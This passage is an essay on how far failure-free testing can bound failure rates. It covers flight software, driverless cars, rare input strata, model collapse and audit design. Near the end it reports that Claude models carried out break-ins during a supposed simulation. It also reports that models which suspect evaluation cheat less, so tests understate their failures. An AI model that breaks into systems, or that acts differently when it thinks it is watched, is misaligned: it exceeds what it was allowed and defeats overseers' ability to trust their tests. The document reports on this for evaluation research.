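Showing at 95% confidence that a system meets a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour, or one failure in a billion hours, would take about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing. One copy would have to run for about 342,000 years, and ten copies running side by side would take about 34,000 years. Butler and Finelli say that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten copies. At the lenient end of the range, 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, ten copies would need about 340 years.

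The unit of a failure limit, such as per answer or per flight, matters as much as the number. A flight-control program responds to at least ten inputs a second, so it handles at least 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the risk for the whole flight at 10<sup>−9</sup>, the program may fail on no more than about three inputs in a thousand trillion. The same conversion applies to language models. If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 answers, someone who receives 50 answers a day would see a failure about once every 200 days.

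Butler and Finelli considered testing faster than real time as one of several ways round the problem. If a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can compress millennia of use into 1.32 years. A flight-control program already runs close to the full speed of its computer, so its tests can't be sped up this way. Language models are better suited to this approach, since a developer can generate thousands of answers at once. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it, and for language models this checking takes 1,000 hours.

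Another idea is to fix each bug that testing reveals and predict the program's reliability from the trend in its failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier NASA experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after its sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of the failure rates and extended it to estimate that the program would need 23 fixes to meet a flight-control requirement. Engineers could expect to wait about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd bug. The prediction also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

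Combining several versions of a program reduces the testing required only if engineers assume that the versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions, each of which fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, and engineers could calculate that rate after testing each version to a modest standard. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Without assuming independence, engineers have to check that joint failures are rare enough, which takes as much testing as checking the whole system.

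When developers put a safety filter behind a language model, they can multiply the two failure rates only if the filter's miss rate holds for the harmful answers that this model actually gives. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and the filter misses one harmful answer in 100, two fairly small tests can seem to establish a combined rate of 1 in 100,000. But a filter that struggles with the same unusual phrasings as the model would miss many more than one in 100 of the model's harmful answers.

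Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept much weaker requirements for life-critical software or stop claiming to have measured its reliability by experiment. A program may still meet a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup>, but nobody can show that by running it. Butler and Finelli also warned that the effects of insufficiently reliable software were already appearing in life-critical systems, and that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent without a major change in how engineers design and verify software.

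### Miles without a death

The public debate over self-driving cars raised the same question. Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock used the success-run formula to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

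That calculation requires the fewest miles of their three, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were truly 20% safer than human drivers, they would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. Tests based on less serious events require far fewer miles. A fleet could show that its rate of reported injuries was no higher than the human rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use deaths in test driving to establish that the cars were safe before selling them.

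Ten years later, the mileage exists, though it came from a public taxi service and not from testing before release. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin, however, where the cars had driven relatively little, their crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

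After about 170 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. By the end of June 2026, the total was 271.3 million miles and Waymo put the reduction at 95%, or about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference that large.

This agrees with Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, in which the miles needed to show an improvement fall quickly as the improvement grows. For deaths, showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, and showing a 20% improvement would take 11 billion. Waymo's reduction in serious injuries is far larger than either, and serious injuries are more common than deaths.

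Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them as a separate category. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have one death or none about 21% of the time, so even a single death would leave it unclear whether the fleet was safer. The distance required for a 95% certificate rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to about 435 million with one and about 578 million with two.

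The producer's risk applies here too. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have only a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If they caused 20% fewer, the chance would be 9%. A test that required zero deaths over that distance would therefore reject many fleets that were saving lives.

More miles will help, and Waymo's fleet is adding them quickly. Waymo (2026) had counted 220 million by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million more in the next three months, which would take the hypothetical 100 cars more than two years. But the national death rate is only a rough benchmark for this fleet, because it covers motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparisons use passenger vehicles on surface streets in the cities where it operates. Kalra and Paddock also warned that the human rate changes over time, having fallen from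 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

These results all depend on knowing both the number of failures and the number of trials. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate how often the other companies' vehicles crash. The researchers also had to read the reports of 736 crashes to decide which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, a method Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as fleets grow. Crashes are at least easy to notice, whereas a fluent answer that gives a dangerous dose looks like any other answer until somebody checks it. A language model's developer therefore cannot simply count the failures reported each day and divide by a million daily uses.

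Waymo's total also combines miles from many versions of its software. The company defends this as common practice in vehicle safety research and notes that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but it doesn't certify the latest release, which has driven only some of those miles. Waymo evaluates each new version separately before using it. A developer who added up 300 clean answers from each of 100 rounds of self-training would have 30,000, just over the number the success-run formula requires, but only 300 would come from the model about to be deployed.

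## Why damage confined to rare inputs escapes a routine audit

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can describe two different models. One makes occasional mistakes on questions of every kind. The other gives a dangerous answer whenever someone asks about a drug overdose, which happens once in 10,000 uses, and answers everything else correctly. A random audit of 300 answers has the same 97% chance of finding nothing wrong with either model, although the second fails everyone who asks about an overdose.

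### The overall rate as a sum over strata

A stratum is a defined part of the inputs, such as medical emergencies. If the strata do not overlap and together cover all use, the overall failure rate is

*p* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + … = Σ *w*<sub>s</sub>*p*<sub>s</sub>

where *w*<sub>s</sub> is the share of use that falls in stratum *s* and *p*<sub>s</sub> is the model's failure rate there.

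Suppose medical emergencies make up 0.1% of a model's use, and a round of self-training raises the failure rate on them from 1% to 50%. Failures in emergencies then rise from 0.001% of all uses (0.001 × 0.01) to 0.05% (0.001 × 0.5), which raises the overall failure rate by only 0.049 percentage points. At a million uses a day, this is an increase from 10 failures in medical emergencies a day to 500.

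Reviewers who read 300 random answers have a 74% chance (0.999<sup>300</sup>) of seeing no emergency at all. Because the model may handle some emergencies well, their chance of seeing no failure on an emergency is higher, at 86% (0.9995<sup>300</sup>). They would have to read 5,990 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

Real models also make ordinary mistakes, which make the change even harder to detect. Suppose the model fails on 2% of all other uses, mostly in small ways, such as getting the date of a film wrong.

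| | Before the damage | After the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on emergencies | 1% | 50% |
| Contribution of emergencies to the overall rate | 0.001% | 0.050% |
| Contribution of all other uses | 1.998% | 1.998% |
| Overall failure rate | 1.999% | 2.048% |
| Average number of failures in 300 answers | 6.00 | 6.14 |

Chance typically moves the number of failures in such an audit by two or three, so reviewers could easily count eight before the damage and five after it. Using the method Kaur used to compare two models, they would need about a million answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the overall failure rate. Only about one failure in 41 would come from an emergency, and a reviewer who saw it would have to recognise that it mattered more than the others. Ten answers to emergency questions would reveal the damage 99.9% of the time, which is the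 reason to audit dangerous inputs separately.

Even a clean audit only weakly limits the failure rate in a small stratum. No term in the sum can be negative, so a stratum's failure rate can be as high as *p*/*w*<sub>s</sub>, capped at 100%. After 300 clean answers, the upper bound on the overall rate is about 1%. The model could fail on every emergency and add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, so this bound does not limit the failure rate on emergencies. Even if 29,956 clean answers certify an overall limit of 1 in 10,000, the model could still fail on one emergency in ten.

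### Weighting failures by severity

In an overall failure rate, a wrong film date counts as much as a wrong answer about an overdose. To reflect the stakes, examiners can give each stratum a severity weight, *h*<sub>s</sub>, for the average harm that one failure there causes. Over *N* uses, the expected harm is

*H* = *N* Σ *w*<sub>s</sub>*p*<sub>s</sub>*h*<sub>s</sub>

Suppose an ordinary mistake has a weight of 1 and a mistake in an emergency 10,000. Before the damage, the expected harm per use is 0.01998 × 1 + 0.00001 × 10,000, or about 0.12. Afterwards it is 0.01998 × 1 + 0.0005 × 10,000, or about 5.02. The damage therefore multiplies the expected harm by about 42 while raising the failure rate by only about 2.5%.

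The figure of 10,000 is a value judgement, and some people would refuse to put the two mistakes on one scale, but the conclusion also holds for much smaller weights. With a weight of 100, the expected harm still more than triples, and with any weight above 40, emergencies cause most of the harm after the damage. Examiners who report an unweighted rate have also chosen a weight, because they have set every *h*<sub>s</sub> to 1.

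But weighting cannot make up for missing cases. In the 86% of audits with no failure from an emergency, the weighted estimate of harm would be about 0.02 per use, which includes no harm from emergencies. In an audit with one such failure, the estimate would be about 33 per use, more than six times the true figure.

The inputs with the highest stakes are often this rare in practice. Besides the 1 message in 10,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the 0.05% message rate, a random sample of 300 messages would contain no sign of suicidal thoughts or intent 86% of the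 time.

A model can do badly on rare messages without visibly changing its overall failure rate. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, an earlier version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for an updated version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to provoke bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. But even if the earlier version had mishandled 73% of all messages with signs of psychosis or mania, those failures would have amounted to about 1 in 13,700 messages. An audit of 300 random messages would have had a 98% chance of including none of them.

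OpenAI says that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change its estimates substantially. Even a reviewer who found one of these conversations might not count the response as a failure, since the clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### How self-training can lose rare cases first

A round of self-training can damage a rare stratum and spare the rest simply because of sampling. Imagine a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, and a loop that trains each new version on *n* examples from the previous one. A case with frequency *f* is absent from those examples with probability

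(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The same expression gives both the chance of a clean audit and the chance that a training set contains no instance of a rare case. If a case occurs once in 10,000 examples, a training set of 10,000 will miss it 37% of the time. If that happens, the next version of the model never produces the case, so it cannot return in later rounds.

| Original frequency of the case | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 5 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
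|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 97% | 98% |

With 10,000 examples per training round, common cases survive and rare ones mostly disappear. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves a similar relationship for words. The number of rounds before a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

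Unlike this simple model, language models can produce sentences that were not in their training data, and they keep some knowledge from earlier training, so a case may survive even if one round's data lack it. But developers often generate training data with settings that favour likely outputs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists low temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, among the settings that remove rare events from the generated data. At a temperature of 0.5, a model choosing between options with probabilities of 99% and 1% picks the rarer one only about once in 9,800 attempts, so one round at that setting can make a 1-in-100 event about 100 times rarer.

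Filters can do further damage. If a model answers an unusual question correctly three times and gives the same wrong answer five times, the majority filter that Xu and colleagues examined trains it on the wrong answer. Each round of that loop uses 256 problems, and a random set of that size has a 77% chance of including none from a category that makes up 0.1% of use.

### Whether real data protect rare cases

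In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea that self-training erodes rare cases. In the early stage of what they called model collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, meaning its rare cases. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They derived the early loss from a resampling model like the one above and ran an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Each new version trained on text generated by the previous one and became worse at predicting human text. The decline was minor when every round kept 10% of the original data.

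The experiment gave weaker evidence about rare cases than the mathematics did, because it measured average performance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that it did not show a loss of the tails. Later versions of the model favoured text to which the original assigned high probability, but they also produced strange text that the original would never have produced.

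Other researchers objected that the loop was unrealistic, since developers don't throw away their human data after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. The models' error on held-out stories kept rising when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the output to the existing data.

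Some theoretical results are less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that models trained on a mix of real and synthetic data generally still lose some performance unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) showed that well-behaved models avoid collapse when data accumulate, but that some models collapse severely even then. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit.

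There is strong evidence that keeping real data helps keep average error stable, but a model can lose rare cases while its average error stays stable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to have disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues think the predicted catastrophes are avoidable, but they still expect models to lose some of the tail and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly.

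Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, counted how many rare words, those outside the 1,000 most common, remained in the training text after ten rounds of training. Each round started again from the original OPT-125m and trained it on a mixture of fresh human text and output from the previous round's model. Perplexity in the table, which measures how poorly the model predicts human text, began at 47.

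| Share of fresh human text | Rare words kept | Perplexity after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 102 |
| 10% | 69% | 68 |
| 30% | 81% | 56 |
| 50% | 89% | 52 |

Fresh text helps, but some rare words disappeared even when it made up half of the training data. Without fresh text, a filter that kept the half of the output the model rated most likely left only 5% of the rare words, while keeping a random half left 57%. Le also tested a much simpler model based on counts of word sequences. It lost four in five rare words over twelve rounds of training only on its own output, and none when all past data accumulated. The second result is almost guaranteed, because the original text never leaves the training data.

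A model can get worse at using a word that remains in its training text, so Le also tested the models themselves. After repeated rounds of training on research abstracts with 30% fresh text, the model gave rare words in human writing a probability about 38% lower than a model trained only on fresh text did. For common words, the probability was about 19% lower.

In another experiment, Le invented 2,000 people and trained the model on where each one lived, mentioning some far more often than others. After several rounds with 30% fresh text, the model gave the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% for a model trained only on fresh text. Yet its accuracy on the 200 people mentioned most often barely fell. Those 200 account for about 72% of all mentions, so an examiner who drew questions in proportion to mentions would mostly ask about facts the model still got right.

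Self-training did not always reduce the model's knowledge. When each round continued from the previous version instead of starting again from the original, the model got 65% of the cities right, because each round added facts from the fresh text. But the same approach worsened the loss of rare words in the research abstracts, so a developer can't assume that a loop that preserves one kind of rare knowledge will preserve another.

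In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real radiology reports and then only on the models' own output. By the fourth generation, none of the generated reports they sampled mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture, while common findings such as pneumonia still appeared. A second model wrote reports on real chest X-rays, but each new generation learned only from the previous generation's reports. Its rate of false reassurance, which means reporting no acute findings despite a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

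Some automatic measures missed the decline. In a similar experiment with notes from an eye clinic, the number of different words more than tripled, but much of the growth came from irrelevant words. A radiologist reading 300 of the X-ray reports would still have noticed the problem, because the model's vocabulary had shrunk to 94 words and it was giving many patients identical reports. The experiment shows which findings survive an extreme loop, but a loop that keeps some real data is harder to audit, because its common answers can remain good while its rare ones get worse.

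Filtering training data for correct answers can also concentrate it on what a model already does well. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a model that answers questions about images on its own correct answers. The original questions were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty. In the data the model generated, the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest had almost disappeared, and the imbalance grew with each round. Average accuracy on three tests still rose from about 31% to 41%, so a developer watching only the average would have seen only improvement. Hard questions need not be rare, but the same filter would reduce the share of any rare kind of input on which the model often fails.

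Developers may be able to predict some of these losses. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes a way to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen fraction of its original level. Like Le's word counts, this method requires the developer to know which group to watch.

### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

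Examiners can calculate a failure rate for each stratum only if someone has recorded which inputs belong to it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of unrecorded strata in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their best-known example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 overall, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking a random X-ray that shows a collapsed lung above a random one that doesn't.

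The labels did not record whether a patient already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the cases the model had missed and noticed that many had no drain. When the researchers added this label, the model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without one. It appeared to have partly learned to recognise the treatment. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model performed worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

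These patients made up a fifth of the collapsed lungs in the test, so they were not especially rare. The missing label hid the problem, and a larger sample would have produced the same reassuring average. The radiologist found the pattern by studying failures, which reviewers cannot do when an audit finds none.

In a second example, a model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that were subtle. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases and about a third of the misses. Even when subtle fractures are labeled, 38 cases give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, because four misses would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 25%.

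Experts can list important subgroups in advance, but they may overlook one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used an algorithm to cluster X-rays by the features the model had extracted. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where chest drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors and 17% of those in a cluster with many. On X-rays of limbs, it barely separated images with metal implants from those without. The method also considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so it would have missed a very small subgroup.

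Hidden subgroups remain a problem in medical imaging because clinically important failures do not always match the information that hospitals record (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026). Clustering may also miss these failures, because developers train networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as how a hospital took them, and those differences may cause the errors (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026). *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of language models, concludes that current evaluation practices obscure rare but consequential failures.

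### Faults that users noticed first

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic declared the problem resolved on 17 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

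The faults were not always rare. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one bug misrouted 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. A random sample of 300 requests from that hour would have contained about 48 misrouted requests. But the bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, and Anthropic explained that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only whether Claude completes a task will therefore miss many of the errors users see along the way, even with a larger sample.

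Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a later bug that affected a narrower group of inputs, coding assistant sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software should have cleared Claude's earlier reasoning once, when the user returned, but it kept clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

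Two other changes hurt quality in the same weeks. One was an instruction to write shorter answers, which had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, and the drop appeared in only one of those. Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The company at first struggled to tell them from normal variation in feedback.

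Users exposed these faults because many noticed that their assistant had become worse. Complaints are a less reliable warning when a fault affects only a rare kind of input, because fewer users encounter it. Suppose users report one bad answer in a hundred. At a million uses a day, the model that fails on half of all medical emergencies would draw about five complaints a day about emergencies and about 200 about ordinary mistakes.

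## When the bound does not apply

The rule of three assumes that an audit consists of *n* independent trials on the model people will use, that the inputs are drawn from real use, and that reviewers notice every failure. Few audits meet all these conditions. When one doesn't, the bound of 3/*n* is usually too low, which makes the model look safer than the evidence supports. Examiners can correct for some of these problems with simple arithmetic, but correcting for others requires an assumption they cannot check by reading the sample.

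### Families of related prompts

Kaur points out that the prompts in a safety suite often come from a small number of templates and paraphrases. A model that handles one prompt from a template well will probably handle the others well too, so 300 such prompts provide less information than 300 unrelated ones.

The standard correction is the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family, which is 0 if the prompts are unrelated and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The formula comes from the variance of the number of failures in a family. If the prompts are unrelated, that variance is *m* times the variance for one prompt. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, because each prompt's outcome is correlated with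 those of the *m* − 1 others.

For families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. An audit of 300 prompts then carries about as much information as 158 unrelated ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. For families of 25 with the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4 and the bound rises to 3.4%.

Kaur describes this use of the design effect as a first-order heuristic. It corrects a variance, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all. The effective sample size is also rarely a whole number, and the Clopper-Pearson method needs an actual count of trials. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model instead, in which each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean *p*. If *c* = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that a family of *m* prompts produces no failures is the product of the terms

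1 − *cp*/(*c* + *i*), for *i* = 0, 1, …, *m* − 1

The examiners then find the value of *p* at which there is a 5% chance that no family shows a failure. The table shows the results for 300 prompts in 30 families of ten.

| Correlation within families (ρ) | Design effect | Bound using the design effect | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5% | 3.4% |
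| 1 | 10 | 10% | 9.5% |

The design effect is the more cautious method here, but both methods require a value for ρ, and the examiners can't estimate it from a clean audit because there are no failures to show whether they tend to cluster within families. The examiners can use a value from an earlier audit that contained failures, or they can assume the worst case and count families instead of prompts, which gives 30 trials and a bound of 9.5%.

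Testing by conversation raises the same problem. If an expert sends a model a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial requires repeating the attempt from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

### Many answers to one prompt

Examiners can also enlarge a sample by asking for several answers to each prompt, but whether this helps depends on how failures are spread across prompts. If a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, an audit of 300 prompts with one answer each has a 5% chance of missing the problem, while an audit of 30 prompts with ten answers each has a 74% chance. If instead each answer to any prompt had an independent 1% chance of failing, both audits would have a 5% chance of missing it. Examiners don't know in advance which kind of model they have,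 so when auditing the overall failure rate they should use a new prompt for each answer.

In the 2023 Claude 2 test, four of 328 prompts drew a harmful response. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can do this. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not publish how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Anthropic reported that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, so the failures clustered by prompt.

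Repeated answers to a prompt are the right evidence for a question about that prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies how many answers a model gives to one prompt before the first unsafe one. If the answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability one in a million, it takes a million answers on average to get an unsafe one, and ten answers will almost certainly all look safe. Independence can also fail here, because a regenerated reply in ChatGPT may depend on the earlier replies, and an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal. The paper's method allows any dependence among answers to the same prompt, but it still needs prompts drawn independently from one distribution.

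### Test inputs and real inputs

An audit bounds the failure rate only on the distribution it sampled. Kaur gives an example showing that the bound need not hold on other distributions. Suppose a model fails on every input of a certain kind, which makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts but 90% of real use. The model has a 99.7% chance of passing a 300-prompt test, yet it fails on at least 90% of prompts in real use. A longer test doesn't help, because the same argument works with a kind of input that is even rarer in the test. Without some link between the test and real use, a clean result puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use.

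A test can still bound the failure rate in use if there is a known limit on how much the inputs in use differ from those in the test. If no kind of input is more than *c* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *c* times the rate in the test, and the bound becomes 3*c*/*n*. With *c* = 10, an audit of 300 answers gives a bound of 10%. If the test inputs are sampled at random from real use, *c* is 1. For a prepared suite, *c* is usually unknown, and it is infinite if the suite leaves out something that users ask.

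Kaur also measured how different two suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from 9,089 real user queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a similarity score based on shared words, prompts from the suites averaged 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. A score based on a neural network's representation of each sentence gave 0.19 and 0.055. By two other measures, the suites were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so passing both does not mean a model has been tested on ordinary use.

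These figures have a narrow meaning because LMSYS-Chat-1M contains ordinary use, while the suites imitate people who are trying to cause harm. The suites could differ greatly from ordinary chats and still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the suites. A difference in wording also doesn't establish whether the bound is too high or too low. A suite of unusually provocative prompts may overstate the failure rate in ordinary use and still contain nothing like the question about a drug overdose that the model gets wrong.

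Small differences between distributions can matter as much as large ones. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes programs with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. In that mode the program returns values that interest its maintainers and routinely fails at its normal job. The supplier's operating records usually contain no such episodes. If a new customer's inputs occasionally include that combination, the program will occasionally fail, even if the inputs otherwise match the records.

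The missing condition may lie outside the program's inputs. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Ladkin also reports, in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2015), that reliability engineers had given him wrong answers when asked whether the confidence figures apply to every distribution of inputs.

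Developers often add the missing condition to the test only after an incident. The break-ins by Claude models happened after a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet during what they had been told was a simulation. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. This closes one known gap, but the general remedy is still to draw test cases from actual use.

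### Clean audits from earlier training rounds

The binomial calculation requires every trial to have the same probability of failure, a condition that *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* sets out for software in general. Each round of a self-training loop can change that probability, so 300 clean answers from each of 100 rounds cannot be treated as 30,000 trials of the same model.

The pooled sample does bound something. If the models' failure rates are *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>100</sub>, the chance that all 100 audits are clean is very close to

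e<sup>−300(*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>100</sub>)</sup>

Setting this to 5% shows that the sum of the 100 rates is below about 1%, so their average is below 1 in 10,000. But the latest model could account for the whole sum. If the first 99 models never failed and the last one failed in 1% of uses, all 100 audits would still find no failures 5% of the time. The 95% bound for the model that the developer is about to release is therefore still 1%, the same as the bound from that model's audit alone.

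To get more out of the old audits, the developer has to make an assumption about training, such as that one round can multiply the failure rate by at most a factor *g*. A model from *j* rounds ago then had at least 1/*g*<sup>*j*</sup> of the current failure rate, so 300 clean answers from it count as 300/*g*<sup>*j*</sup> clean answers from the current model.

| Most that one round can multiply the failure rate by | Equivalent clean answers after 100 rounds | 95% bound for the latest model |
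|---|---|---|
| 1 (no increase) | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.01 | about 19,100 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 1.1 | about 3,300 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 2 | about 600 | 1 in 200 |
| No limit | 300 | 1 in 100 |

If a round can double the failure rate, 99 earlier audits provide only as much evidence as one more audit of the current model. Even a possible increase of 1% a round cuts the effective size of the pooled sample by more than a third. The assumption is also least plausible for rare failures. If a round's training data contain no examples of a rare case, the failure rate on that case may rise from almost zero to almost 100% in one step, which no modest value of *g* allows for. Treating earlier versions as prior evidence about the new one requires a similar judgement about how much training can change the model.

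### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect they are being tested. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it does in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, and Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, though peralice calls these results very tentative. If a test reduced a model's failures by the same factor, 300 clean answers would support a bound of about 5% on its failure rate in use, instead of 1%. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*,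 Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. What a model believed the evaluation was testing mattered more than whether it knew it was being evaluated.

More realistic tests are a partial remedy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated work inside an AI laboratory and produced transcripts that four models could barely distinguish from transcripts of real use.

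### Failures that reviewers miss

If reviewers recognise only a share *s* of the failures they read, they record failures at a rate of *ps*. A clean audit bounds that lower rate, so

*ps* < 3/*n*, which gives *p* < 3/(*ns*)

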